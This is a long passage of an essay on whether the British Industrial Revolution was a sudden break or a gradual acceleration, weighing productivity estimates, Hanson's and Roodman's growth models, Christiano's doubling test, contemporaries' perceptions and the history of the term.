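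Suppose a factory has 100 workers and makes 100 carts a year. It installs electric motors, and 10 of the workers spend a year planning a new layout and training the others. The factory makes 90 carts that year, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the 10 workers have produced something valuable. The next year everyone is back to making carts, and the factory makes 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because part of the rise is a return on the previous year's unrecorded investment. The error in measured productivity growth is negative at first and positive later, so its graph is shaped like a J. The error disappears once this hidden investment and the assets it creates grow steadily.

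Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than it would cost to replace its buildings and equipment, the firm presumably owns something that its accounts omit. They estimate that counting the hidden assets linked to computer hardware and software makes US total factor productivity 11.3 percent higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. If so, official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The method may overstate the gap, since share prices can also be high because a firm has little competition or investors are too optimistic.

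Hidden investment of this kind was too small to have concealed a large early effect of steam. Britain added 125,000 steam horsepower between 1800 and 1830, at a cost of about £60 each. That is £7.5 million, or £250,000 a year, when annual national income was around £300 million. Even if mill owners spent ten times as much on training and reorganization as on the engines, the missing output would be under 1 percent of national income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Engels' Pause in British wages as a possible example of the J-curve, but population growth can explain the pause without any unrecorded investment.

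### What steam made possible

One objection to Crafts's figures is that they omit spillovers, which may be the most important effect of a general-purpose technology. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that the Corliss engine, an American design whose better valves supplied steadier power and used less fuel, had such effects. It helped manufacturers gather in cities and build larger factories, they argued, which made them more productive in ways that the engine's price would not reflect.

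Crafts replies that such effects were probably small before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's impact look even later. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Early railways also did little to change where people and firms were located, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow.

National productivity figures support him on the timing. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.19 percent a year in 1800–30, so spillovers from steam could not have added more than that, even if nothing else had improved. In 1856–73 it grew by 1.34 percent a year, and cheaper steam power and better railways directly explain about 0.2 points of that. Spillovers could account for a good part of the rest, so steam may have mattered much more after 1850 than Crafts's estimates suggest.

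Growth accounting also cannot show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. Investors would have put some of the money they spent on steam into alternatives such as canals and waterwheels, so steam's true contribution is smaller than the estimates. But Wrigley's argument that an economy without coal would eventually have stalled implies a much larger contribution.

Crafts measured the effect of several technologies together by taking Harley's estimate for the modernizing industries between 1780 and 1860 and adding the effect of their new capital. He estimated that these industries contributed 0.46 percentage points of the 0.78 percent annual growth in output per worker. That growth rate was slightly under half a point higher than in 1700–80, so these industries could account for nearly all of the acceleration. The calculation uses older output estimates, and its eighty-year average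 hides how much of the gain came after 1830.

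## Measuring the transition in years or in doublings

Steam made its largest contribution to British growth about a century after Watt's patent. Whether a century is a long time depends on how fast the economy is growing. In a century, an economy that doubles every 900 years grows by 8 percent, while one that doubles every 20 years grows 32-fold. If an economy starts at the slower rate, a change in growth that takes a century is over before growth at the old rate would have added much.

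There are three ways to measure the length of a transition between growth modes:

1. in years
2. in doublings at the old rate (the number of years divided by the old doubling time)
3. in doublings at the new rate (the number of years divided by the new doubling time)

A hundred-year transition between the two economies above lasts 0.11 doublings at the old rate and 5 at the new one. Years matter most to the people who live through the change. Doublings at the old rate show how quickly the transition came compared with the growth people were used to, and doublings at the new rate show how gradual it was compared with the growth that followed. In Britain, growth of total output began to rise in 1781 and peaked in 1857. At Crafts and Mills's trend rates, those 76 years were about two thirds of a doubling at the old rate and a little over two at the new one.

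### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998), an economist at George Mason University, applied the idea of growth modes to the past two million years. His data came mostly from the economic historian Bradford DeLong. For the period without output statistics, DeLong (1998) had inferred world output mainly from population, because income per person had long been roughly constant.

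Hanson's model has an old mode, x, and a new mode, y, each growing at a constant rate. In the revision of May 2000, he combined them like this:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If the power a is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes. The larger a is, the closer the total comes to the bigger mode, and the more abruptly growth switches from one rate to the other. As a approaches zero, the switch becomes arbitrarily slow. The table gives his preferred fit.

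| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Power a of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

In the fit, industrialization is the gradual transition and farming the sharp one. Hanson attributes the difference to competition: farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson again concluded that the Industrial Revolution was smoother because industry complemented farming.

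The formula also gives the length of each transition. Total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight of the new mode is:

w = yᵃ ÷ (xᵃ + yᵃ)

The new mode's weight divided by the old mode's, w ÷ (1 − w), equals (y/x)ᵃ. If the new mode's growth rate is higher by Δg, this ratio grows at a rate of a × Δg. For w to go from 10 to 90 percent, the ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, which is 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so:

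years from 10 to 90 percent = 4.39 ÷ (a × Δg)

The transition takes about 2,400 years for farming, where Δg is 0.076 percent a year, and about 430 years for industry, where Δg is 10.9 percent a year.

Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four modes with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He found it hard to say what the 58-year mode represented, as it seemed only to slow the change from farming to industry. If that change counts as a single transition, world growth takes about 260 years, from the 1690s to about 1960, to cover the middle 80 percent of the distance between the 860-year and 15-year rates. The next table compares the two models.

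| Model | Transition | Years | Doublings at the old rate | Doublings at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three modes, adjustable switch | To farming | 2,400 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| Three modes, adjustable switch | To industry | 430 | 0.5 | 68 |
| Sum of four modes | To farming | 5,500 | 0.02 | 6.4 |
| Sum of four modes | To industry | 260 | 0.3 | 17 |

In both models industrialization was faster in years and slower in doublings, whether at the old rate or the new one.

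Hanson has described the transitions differently elsewhere. His later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, calls them abrupt because each took much less time than the old economy took to double. That is true of farming, but in his preferred model industrialization took about half the old doubling time. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the transitions were "similar in their degree of suddenness". His fits contradict this, since in the preferred one industrialization took about 25 times as many doublings of the new economy as farming did.

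There is little reason to trust the exact figure of 68 doublings, however. The three-mode model fits the data only slightly better than the sum of four modes, with an average error of 1.7 percent rather than 1.8. It also forecasts less accurately. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the sum of four modes predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode model predicted 22-fold. DeLong's figures show 37-fold growth.

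The three-mode model also places the world today in the middle of industrialization. The weight of industry reaches 10 percent around 1806 and 90 percent only around 2234, when output would be growing by about 10 percent a year. The model implies that growth should have averaged more than 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. World output doubled in those years, a rate of 3.7 percent a year, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

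Part of this gap comes from the data. Hanson used a version of DeLong's series that multiplies the rise in income per person since 1800 by four, because about three quarters of world spending now goes to kinds of goods that did not exist then. The adjustment, which DeLong called somewhat arbitrary, adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over two centuries and makes the industrial mode look faster than it does in ordinary statistics.

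Defenders of a sharper industrial transition reply that world totals make it look more gradual, because countries industrialized at different times. If ten countries of equal size each switched to fast growth overnight, one every twenty years, world growth would rise over 180 years even though no country had a gradual transition. This is a good reason not to read 430 years as the time any one country took. But the figures for Britain alone also show growth climbing for decades after 1781. Farming spread unevenly too, so correcting for the differences in timing would shorten both transitions.

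### Growth that speeds up all the time

The main rival to Hanson's model has no separate modes. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, Y:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2⁻ᴮ. With B = 1, each takes half as long as the last.

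With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the last. An economy that starts with a doubling time of 900 years then needs 615 years for the next doubling and 420 for the one after that. After ten doublings, or about 2,800 years, the next one takes 20 years. Growth goes from very slow to very fast without any break, so no single century can be identified as the transition.

The usual explanation is the scale effect that Galor and Weil also relied on, in which a growing population and improving technology speed each other up. Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 with population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22.

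Hyperbolic growth cannot continue forever, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite time. With B = 0.55, if one doubling took 20 years, all later doublings combined would take only 43 more, and output would then be infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

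Hanson also tried a hyperbolic curve. His best fit reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, far more than his growth modes had. But the curve was smooth and left out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects last for centuries. Roodman therefore built a hyperbolic model with random shocks, in which a bad century lowers output and so slows growth in the next one. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

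Taken literally, the fitted model implies that output will almost certainly become infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman does not expect this to happen. He reads this result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse.

The shocks also make the date of industrialization very uncertain. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the same work, shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the real figure for 10,000 BC. Growth explodes by 3000 BC in one of them and still has not exploded by AD 5000 in others. The model is compatible with an industrial revolution in almost any century, so its compatibility with one around 1800 is weak evidence for the model.

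Roodman's own test is more demanding. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the model to earlier data only and simulated many paths forward. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths from 1700. Roodman put the chance of a result at least that extreme, in either direction, at about 10 percent, which is not very surprising by itself. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included the earlier surge. If the model were right and the results were independent, three consecutive results in the top tenth would appear among 14 dates only about 1 percent of the time. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

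However, *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), from the research group AI Impacts, plots the size of the world economy against its doubling time, both on logarithmic scales. In this very crude check, industrialization appears almost perfectly on trend. The group's *Historical economic growth trends* gives figures that imply a B of 0.5 to 0.75, close to Roodman's estimate, but also finds that growth fell far behind the trend during the twentieth century.

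Roodman drew a similar graph, in which the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. Its horizontal axis is a logarithmic scale of the years remaining until 2047. The period from 1760 to 1850 takes up about 6 percent of the width, compared with less than 1 percent on an ordinary time axis. The graph can show that a hyperbola describes the long run well, but stretching out recent centuries makes the rise look gentler, so it is a poor guide to whether growth changed suddenly within a few decades. The percentile test is better evidence on that point.

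### Whether the early data can decide

Hanson's modes and Roodman's hyperbola both depend on guesses about how many people lived thousands of years ago. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considers six population datasets and describes all of them as broadly based on educated guesswork. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

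In a hobby project, Ben Garfinkel tested whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data starting in 10,000 BC and added later dates one by one. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave more weight to longer time intervals, B became significant for most of the period, but mainly because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

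Including the Industrial Revolution in the data makes B clearly positive, but this does not help to choose between a single sudden break and a long acceleration. The same regression would also find a positive B if there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2 percent a year afterwards.

Garfinkel concluded that the early data can't settle the question. His interval supports this, because it includes zero but also reaches 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. He leaned towards a one-off transition for other reasons. Britain industrialized before the far more populous China, which is also a problem for Galor and Weil's theory. North and South Korea have grown at very different rates for reasons unrelated to size, which suggests that removing some other barrier can make growth surge.

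Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above zero makes growth accelerate. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also argued that nobody can say which of two models fits better without specifying how random shocks behave, which neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had done. In his paper, Roodman objects that Hanson's formula, taken literally, has the industrial mode growing since the time of our ape-like ancestors, too small for anyone to notice. Hanson had suggested that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, which would avoid this problem, but his formula does not include such a threshold.

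In the discussion that followed Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. A 1.5-fold error in the population of AD 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration after that date. But he thought continuous acceleration was still the better default. A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit much better. Yet it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, because the growth rate kept rising.

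Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500. The period was also unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas let farmers in Europe and Asia feed many more people. He had also listed seven ways in which modern economies differ from earlier ones, from energy sources to schooling. Christiano objected that a long list makes a sudden break harder to explain, because something must have made all seven change together. Garfinkel conceded that causal stories linking them are never fully satisfying, but said they could have changed at about the same time even if no one can explain why.

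They disagreed partly about how to measure the transition. Garfinkel's basic regressions gave each interval between dates the same weight. Christiano wanted to know whether growth tends to speed up within a few doublings of output, however many years those take. In Hanson's preferred model, world output doubled fewer than eight times in the farming mode and more than nine times in the industrial mode. Counted in doublings, the few centuries of industry provide about as much evidence as the millennia of farming, and Christiano gave the years from 1500 to 2000 roughly the same weight as those from 10,000 BC to 1500.

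By the end, the two sides were not far apart. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and Garfinkel thought the two accounts about equally plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes accelerating growth as a reasonable but ambiguous fit and allows for a mixture of the two accounts. A mixture also fits the better-measured part of the record, where growth was rising before 1800 and then rose faster than Roodman's trend for a century.

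### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano had earlier proposed a definition of gradual change that does not require choosing a model. He meant it for AI takeoff, which he would call slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. More generally, change is gradual if any doubling in n years comes only after a complete doubling in 4n years or less.

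The table applies this rule to Christiano's rounded list of world doublings since the year 0, which he took from DeLong's estimates without the adjustment for new goods. The change passes the test if every value in the last column is 4 or less.

| Doubling ended | Length in years | Previous length ÷ this length |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | – |
| 1570 | 600 | 1.7 |
| 1765 | 200 | 3.0 |
| 1860 | 100 | 2.0 |
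| 1900 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 1960 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 1975 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 20 | 0.8 |

The ratio never exceeds 3, so industrialization counts as gradual. Its largest value belongs to the doubling that ended in 1765, before the factories.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* extends the check to earlier dates, again with figures mostly from DeLong. It finds only two failures, both in the early farming era. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, most likely without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. A doubling in the three centuries after 1300 nearly failed, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, but an earlier doubling satisfied the rule.

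This agrees with Hanson's finding that farming was the sharper transition but doesn't independently support it, because both rely on nearly the same guesses about early population. Roodman's series has no figure between 10,000 and 5000 BC, a gap twice as long as the farming transition in Hanson's preferred model.

The test is also easy to pass. A direct drop in doubling time from 900 years to 20 would fail, but two doublings in between, of 225 and 57 years, are enough to pass. A transition of under three centuries can therefore count as gradual. For Britain alone, the test could not have detected a break. Even if growth of total output had jumped overnight in 1781 from Crafts and Mills's earlier trend to their later one, the doubling time would have fallen from about 117 years to 34, a ratio of only 3.4.

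## What people living through it noticed

Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* describes the Industrial Revolution as "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". A man in the street in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through one himself. *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* (Riello and O'Brien, 2004) lists Jane Austen, William Wordsworth, Edmund Burke and the leading economists of the time among those who seemed unaware of any transition to a modern world.

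Many people living through the Industrial Revolution noticed the new machines and the upheaval in how people lived, but very few saw that national growth had risen for good. No statistics existed that could have shown it to them, so they could have missed even a sudden rise.

### Why the economists expected growth to stop

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that England produced much more than it had in 1660, and more in 1660 than a century before that. He thought progress was often too gradual for people to feel from one year to the next, so he recommended comparing dates far apart. He also thought the decline of a single trade or district could make people suspect that the whole country was decaying. He wrote that five years seldom passed without some book or pamphlet claiming to prove that the nation's wealth was shrinking, and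 that many of these were by honest and intelligent people.

In *Of the Profits of Stock*, another chapter of the same book, Smith added that English wealth had been growing "faster and faster" since the time of Henry VIII. This is doubtful. Crafts and Mills fit a single growth rate to total output from 1477 to 1781, and find that output per person grew more slowly after 1707 than just before. Smith may have mistaken steady percentage growth for acceleration, as a reader can when it is plotted on an ordinary graph.

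Adam Smith expected growth to end once a country had as much capital as its land and situation could employ. He used interest rates to judge how near a country was to that point, because merchants with plenty of capital compete for the same business, which lowers their profits and the interest they can pay. England's legal maximum rate had fallen from 10 percent under Henry VIII to 5 percent under Queen Anne. The Dutch government borrowed at 2 percent, while rates in Britain's American colonies ran from 6 to 8 percent. Smith recognized that better machines made workers more productive, but he noted that employers almost always needed more capital to buy them, so growth through machinery would eventually reach the same limit.

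In 1817, David Ricardo explained the limit through farming. Suppose a worker on the best land grows 10 sacks of grain a year and must be paid 6, which leaves the farmer 4. As the population grows, farmers turn to land where a worker grows only 8 sacks and the profit is 2. Farmers then compete for the better land until its rent reaches 2 sacks, so profit there also falls to 2. Once the only land left yields 6 sacks, profit is zero and nobody has a reason to invest. An improvement that raises every yield by a quarter lifts those 6 sacks to 7.5 and restores a profit of 1.5, but the population grows again and farmers move to even poorer land.

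Ricardo accepted that better machinery and farming methods interrupted the fall in profits from time to time. According to HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, his school believed that trade and technical progress might postpone the end of growth but not prevent it. Thomas Malthus also recognized the benefits of machinery, and in 1820 he used cotton as an example of how inventions enrich a country when they open up a large market. But spinning machines did not create farmland, and workers spent most of their wages on food.

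Wrigley argues that these economists reasoned correctly about every economy they knew. With a fixed supply of land, growth made further growth harder, and faster growth would only end sooner. In *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter of *The Path to Sustained Growth*, he writes that long and rapid growth appeared "an idle fancy" to people at the time.

This defence is only partly convincing. By Wrigley's own estimates, coal supplied most of the energy used in England and Wales by the time Ricardo wrote, so Ricardo was describing an economy that had already partly escaped the constraint. He had some excuse, since coal could not feed people or, before the railways, replace many horses. *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* instead holds that these economists "could hardly help but be impressed" by the changes around them. This is compatible with Wrigley's view, because Smith was impressed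 by England's growth and still expected it to end.

The radical writer Thomas Hodgskin saw at the time that economists were neglecting the growth of knowledge. In *Popular Political Economy* (1827), he complained that few of Adam Smith's successors thought it worth mentioning, and that those who did treated it as a matter of accumulating capital. He thought knowledge followed laws of its own. But as a measure of progress, he endorsed the absurd claim that one man in England could do the average work of a thousand people elsewhere.

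### Reports of machines and smoke

Other writers described the new industries with amazement. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate, wrote in *A Treatise on the wealth, power, and resources of the British Empire* (1814) that the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years was almost beyond belief, and he credited steam engines and textile machinery. In his 1835 history of the cotton industry, the newspaper editor Edward Baines stressed "the suddenness of its growth". He reported that British manufacturers had used little more than 3 million pounds of raw cotton a year six decades earlier and now used 280 million, so consumption had doubled about every nine years.

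Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, spent ten years visiting workshops and factories before he published *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* in 1832. He wrote that people of rank in a manufacturing country had little excuse for knowing nothing about the principles behind its greatness, which suggests that most of them knew little about these principles.

Foreigners also came to look. Riello and O'Brien studied about ninety diaries and travel accounts, mostly from 1815 to 1851, and used about seventy. Alexis de Tocqueville counted thirty or forty factories on the hills around Manchester. A visitor named Escher compared factory chimneys to Egyptian obelisks. The Prussian architect Karl Friedrich Schinkel admired the iron roofs and staircases but found the industrial towns depressing. The French economist Michel Chevalier complained that travellers marvelled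 at the docks, chimneys and gaslight without asking where the wealth came from.

Most visitors were more concerned with poverty, child labour and filthy towns than with economic growth. The number of English towns with more than 20,000 people rose from 15 in 1801 to 63 in 1851. Robert Southey, Britain's poet laureate, thought the factory system produced "physical and moral evil, in proportion to the wealth it creates". He was judging how people lived, and could have reached the same view whether national growth was fast or slow.

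Even visitors who admired British industry seldom thought it had changed growth permanently. Giacomo Beltrami, an Italian traveller, believed that farming lasted while industry waxed and waned like the moon. Charles Dupin, a French professor of mechanics, expected France to do the same things more quickly. Almost no western European visitor feared catching up would be especially difficult.

These accounts are not a fair sample of opinion. Travellers who wanted to see the new industries went to Manchester and Birmingham, while much of southern England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland looked as it always had. Most of the governing class lived in the countryside and spent part of the year in London or Bath. Politicians paid more attention to trade statistics than to factories.

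### Macaulay's forecast

Thomas Macaulay, a politician and historian, came closest to predicting lasting growth. In his 1830 review *Southey's Colloquies on Society*, he predicted that fifty million people would live in the British Isles in 1930, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day. He also expected every house to contain machines based on principles not yet discovered. In another passage, reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Lord Macaulay writes a devastating review of Southey's Colloquies*, he claimed that British workers already had more physical comforts than people in any equally large part of the Old World.

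Macaulay's forecast of fifty million people was very close, as the islands had about 49 million in 1931. But it did not depend on any recent change in growth. He argued that the country had been getting richer almost constantly, despite wars, debt and bad government, and that a few bad years did not reverse this: "A single breaker may recede, but the tide is evidently coming in." Someone who believed in steady improvement since the seventeenth century could have written the same. His figure even implied that population growth would slow. The islands had about 24 million people in 1831, so reaching fifty million a century later required growth of about 0.7 percent a year, roughly half the British rate of 1800–30.

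### How long it would have taken to detect

Suppose that someone had kept a good record of output per person and knew its old trend growth. Crafts and Mills estimate that this rate rose from 0.27 to 1.03 percent a year in 1822. The observer could have fitted a straight line to the logarithm of output in the following years and checked whether its slope was clearly above 0.27 percent. If each year's error is independent of the others, then after n years:

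standard error of the slope = yearly error ÷ √(n(n² − 1)/12)

By the usual standard, the rise of 0.76 percentage points takes 14 years to detect. The slope has to exceed the old rate by 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error must be no more than 0.76 ÷ 1.96, or 0.39 points. Crafts and Mills put the yearly error at 5.46 percent, which gives a standard error of 5.46 ÷ √182, or 0.40 points, after 13 years and 5.46 ÷ √227.5, or 0.36 points, after 14.

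But the errors are not independent. In their model, this year's deviation from trend, u, depends on earlier deviations and a new shock, a:

uₜ = 0.531uₜ₋₁ + 0.159uₜ₋₃ + aₜ

Both coefficients are positive, so bad years tend to follow bad years, and a run of them can look like a change in trend. A simple correction divides the yearly error by 1 − 0.531 − 0.159, which raises it to 17.6 percent, and the formula then gives 30 years. This correction is too large for short series. Working through the correlations year by year gives about 25 years.

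Even then, the observer has only a 50 percent chance of detecting the change, because random errors are as likely to lower the estimated slope as to raise it. The table also shows how long the observer must wait for an 80 percent chance, and gives the corresponding results for total output. The last column uses the year-by-year calculation.

| Change in trend growth | Chance of detecting it | Years needed, independent errors | Years needed, persistent errors |
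|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, 0.27 to 1.03 percent in 1822 | 1 in 2 | 14 | 25 |
| Output per person, 0.27 to 1.03 percent in 1822 | 4 in 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Total output, 0.60 to 2.04 percent in 1781 | 1 in 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Total output, 0.60 to 2.04 percent in 1781 | 4 in 5 | 12 | 19 |

Assuming persistent errors, the rise in output per person would have become clear between about 1847 and 1855. Smith died in 1790, Ricardo in 1823 and Malthus in 1834, so none of them could have detected it even with perfect records. The rise in total output would have been clear earlier, between 1795 and 1800. On the curve that Crafts and Mills prefer, where growth first rose to only 1.35 percent and then kept climbing, it would have been clear around 1801. Ricardo and Malthus could have known about the rise in total output if anyone had been measuring it.

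Britain had no census until 1801 and no official estimates of national income until 1941. A real observer would not have known the old growth rate or which year to start looking, and so would have taken longer to detect the change than the table suggests. But some of the error in the yearly figures comes from gaps in the surviving evidence, so a record kept at the time might have been more accurate.

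Detecting a rise would also not have shown that it would last. When Crafts and Mills applied a smoothing filter to data up to 1913, the usual margin of error around trend growth of output per person included zero even after the Industrial Revolution. Because they trust a different model, they reject the conclusion that growth might have been about to reverse. Someone in 1850 would have needed a reason to think that the old limits on growth no longer applied, but the leading economic theory suggested that they still did.

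### Whether silence points to gradual change

People can miss a rapid change if nobody measures it. By Tepper and Borowiecki's figures, British population growth tripled between 1700–60 and 1780–1800. Yet Riello and O'Brien report that before the 1801 census, a significant minority of educated people thought the population was stagnant or falling.

People can also notice slow change. Smith described centuries of English growth. O'Brien notes that Britain's rivals already recognized its lead in trade and farming around 1700, long before the cotton mills. Whether people noticed a change depended on its speed, but also heavily on whether they could see it in the landscape or by comparing one country with another.

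Contemporaries' silence about national growth is therefore very weak evidence for gradualism. Suppose that, without national statistics, a sudden rise in growth had a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed and a gradual rise had a 95 percent chance. The silence would then increase the odds that the rise was gradual rather than sudden by only about 6 percent. Both probabilities are invented, but the result would be similar whenever both kinds of change were likely to go unnoticed.

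Contemporary accounts of sudden change are equally weak evidence for a national break. Baines was right that cotton had grown suddenly, and Crafts and Harley agree with him. They disagree with defenders of a sharp break about how much that growth mattered to the rest of the economy, which no one at the time could measure.

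## Whether "Industrial Revolution" is the wrong name

People who lived through British industrialization had no common name for it. The phrase "industrial revolution" came from French and became common in English only in the 1880s. Historians have objected to it since at least the 1920s, partly because it implies that the change was sudden. Some of the dispute is about what happened in Britain, and some is only about the meaning of "revolution".

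### The phrase before Toynbee

"Revolution" once meant a return to the starting point, as with the seasons or the tides. In the eighteenth century it came to mean a lasting upheaval. Katigbak's *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants* describes how writers applied the word to science and machinery as well as to governments. In 1827 the Paris newspaper *Le Moniteur Universel* used the headline "Grande Révolution Industrielle" for an article about new technology in France.

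Coleman (1989) writes in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* that most early French uses of the term were little more than figures of speech. In 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui noted the industrial revolution's wider social effects. In 1839 the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne gave the subject a chapter and wrote that it had taken definite shape in England by 1770.

English writers hardly used the phrase. Coleman suggests that "revolution" reminded them of the violence in France, and that "industry" still usually meant hard work. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that foreign trade sometimes caused "a complete industrial revolution", but in later editions he weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution".

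Friedrich Engels was the first to use the phrase as the name of a great historical event. In *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), he argued that the steam engine and cotton machinery had transformed the whole of society. He thought England had changed at least as much between 1760 and 1844 as France had between the years before 1789 and the revolution of 1830. He was describing the size of the change over 84 years, and even called the transformation "all the mightier, the more silently it proceeded". But he also believed that rural workers had led an idyllic, unchanging life until the machines came. He took this picture of sudden change partly from the English writer Peter Gaskell.

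### What Toynbee thought was sudden

Arnold Toynbee (1852–1883), an Oxford economist and social reformer, made the phrase "Industrial Revolution" popular in English. His students' notes on his 1881 and 1882 lectures appeared in 1884 as *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England*. Toynbee contrasted the England of 1760 with the England of his own day. He claimed that none of the great mechanical inventions had arrived before 1760, although Newcomen's engines had by then been pumping out mines for almost fifty years.

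Toynbee saw the essence of the revolution as the replacement of medieval rules governing production and trade with competition. He thought this old order had been dissolving slowly until the steam engine and the power loom suddenly broke it up. Masters and workmen who had once shared a house became owners and "hands" who did not know each other. The sudden change he described was therefore mainly social, and he had no estimates of national income to show a jump in growth.

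Toynbee's own figures also show a slower change. He counted 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and more than 100,000 in 1833, although Cartwright had patented the machine in 1785. He put population growth at no more than 3 percent per decade before 1751 and 6 percent per decade for the next thirty years. It then rose to 9, 11, 14 and, in 1811–21, 18 percent. He conceded that the revolution, though rapid, had not come all at once.

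Later writers were less careful. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, a school-history page, quotes an 1896 textbook that called the change "sudden and violent" because the great inventions had all come in little more than twenty years. That reasoning confuses the dates of the inventions with the dates of their effects. William Cunningham, another early economic historian, wrote in *The Industrial Revolution* of the "rapidity and violence" of the seventy years from 1770 to 1840, though he admitted in the same sentence that he had no adequate means of measuring either.

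### Clapham, Nef and Ashton

John Clapham, a Cambridge economic historian, began to replace such descriptions with numbers in 1926, in the first volume of *An Economic History of Modern Britain*. He used censuses and wage records to ask how many people the new methods had reached. He found that no British industry had gone through a complete technical revolution by 1830, and that many workers could buy more with their wages than before, contrary to the usual story of growing misery. Clapham rarely used the phrase "industrial revolution".

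Clapham's method showed how unusual the cotton mill still was. But a count of factory workers in 1830 measures how much had changed by then, and gives little evidence of how quickly the change was happening.

John Nef objected to the usual dates for the Industrial Revolution. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (1943), he wrote that hardly any idea in economic history was more misleading than the one that traces the problems of modern civilization to England between 1760 and 1832. His main evidence for an earlier start was coal output. In 1932 he had estimated that British output rose about fourteenfold between the 1550s and the 1680s, and only about three and a half times over the next century.

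Wrigley's figures for coal use per person also show faster growth in the seventeenth century than in the eighteenth, so Nef was right that industrial growth began early. However, the early coal industry, like the early cotton industry, was too small for its growth to do much for the national economy.

T. S. Ashton kept the name in *The Industrial Revolution* (1948), although he wrote that the changes were social and intellectual as well as industrial, and that "revolution" suggests a suddenness that is not typical of economic life. People used the phrase so widely that he thought it would be "pedantic to offer a substitute". Ashton believed that something new began around 1760. In a passage that Mokyr quotes, he wrote that Britain had experienced no revolution in techniques, industrial structure or social life between 1700 and 1760. The Cambridge occupational records support his claim about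 industrial structure, since most of the movement out of farming happened before 1700.

### Cameron's case against the name

Rondo Cameron, an American economic historian, wanted to abandon the phrase. He set out his case in *The Industrial Revolution: A Misnomer* (1982), *A New View of European Industrialization* (1985) and a third article in 1990. It rests on four premises:

1. The change was long and drawn out.
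2. It affected much more than industry.
3. It was not confined to Britain.
4. The name gives a false idea of how other countries developed.

The evidence for a drawn-out change is good for income per person, which grew slowly until the 1820s. It is weaker for total output, whose growth sped up around 1781, and the change in cotton was not drawn out.

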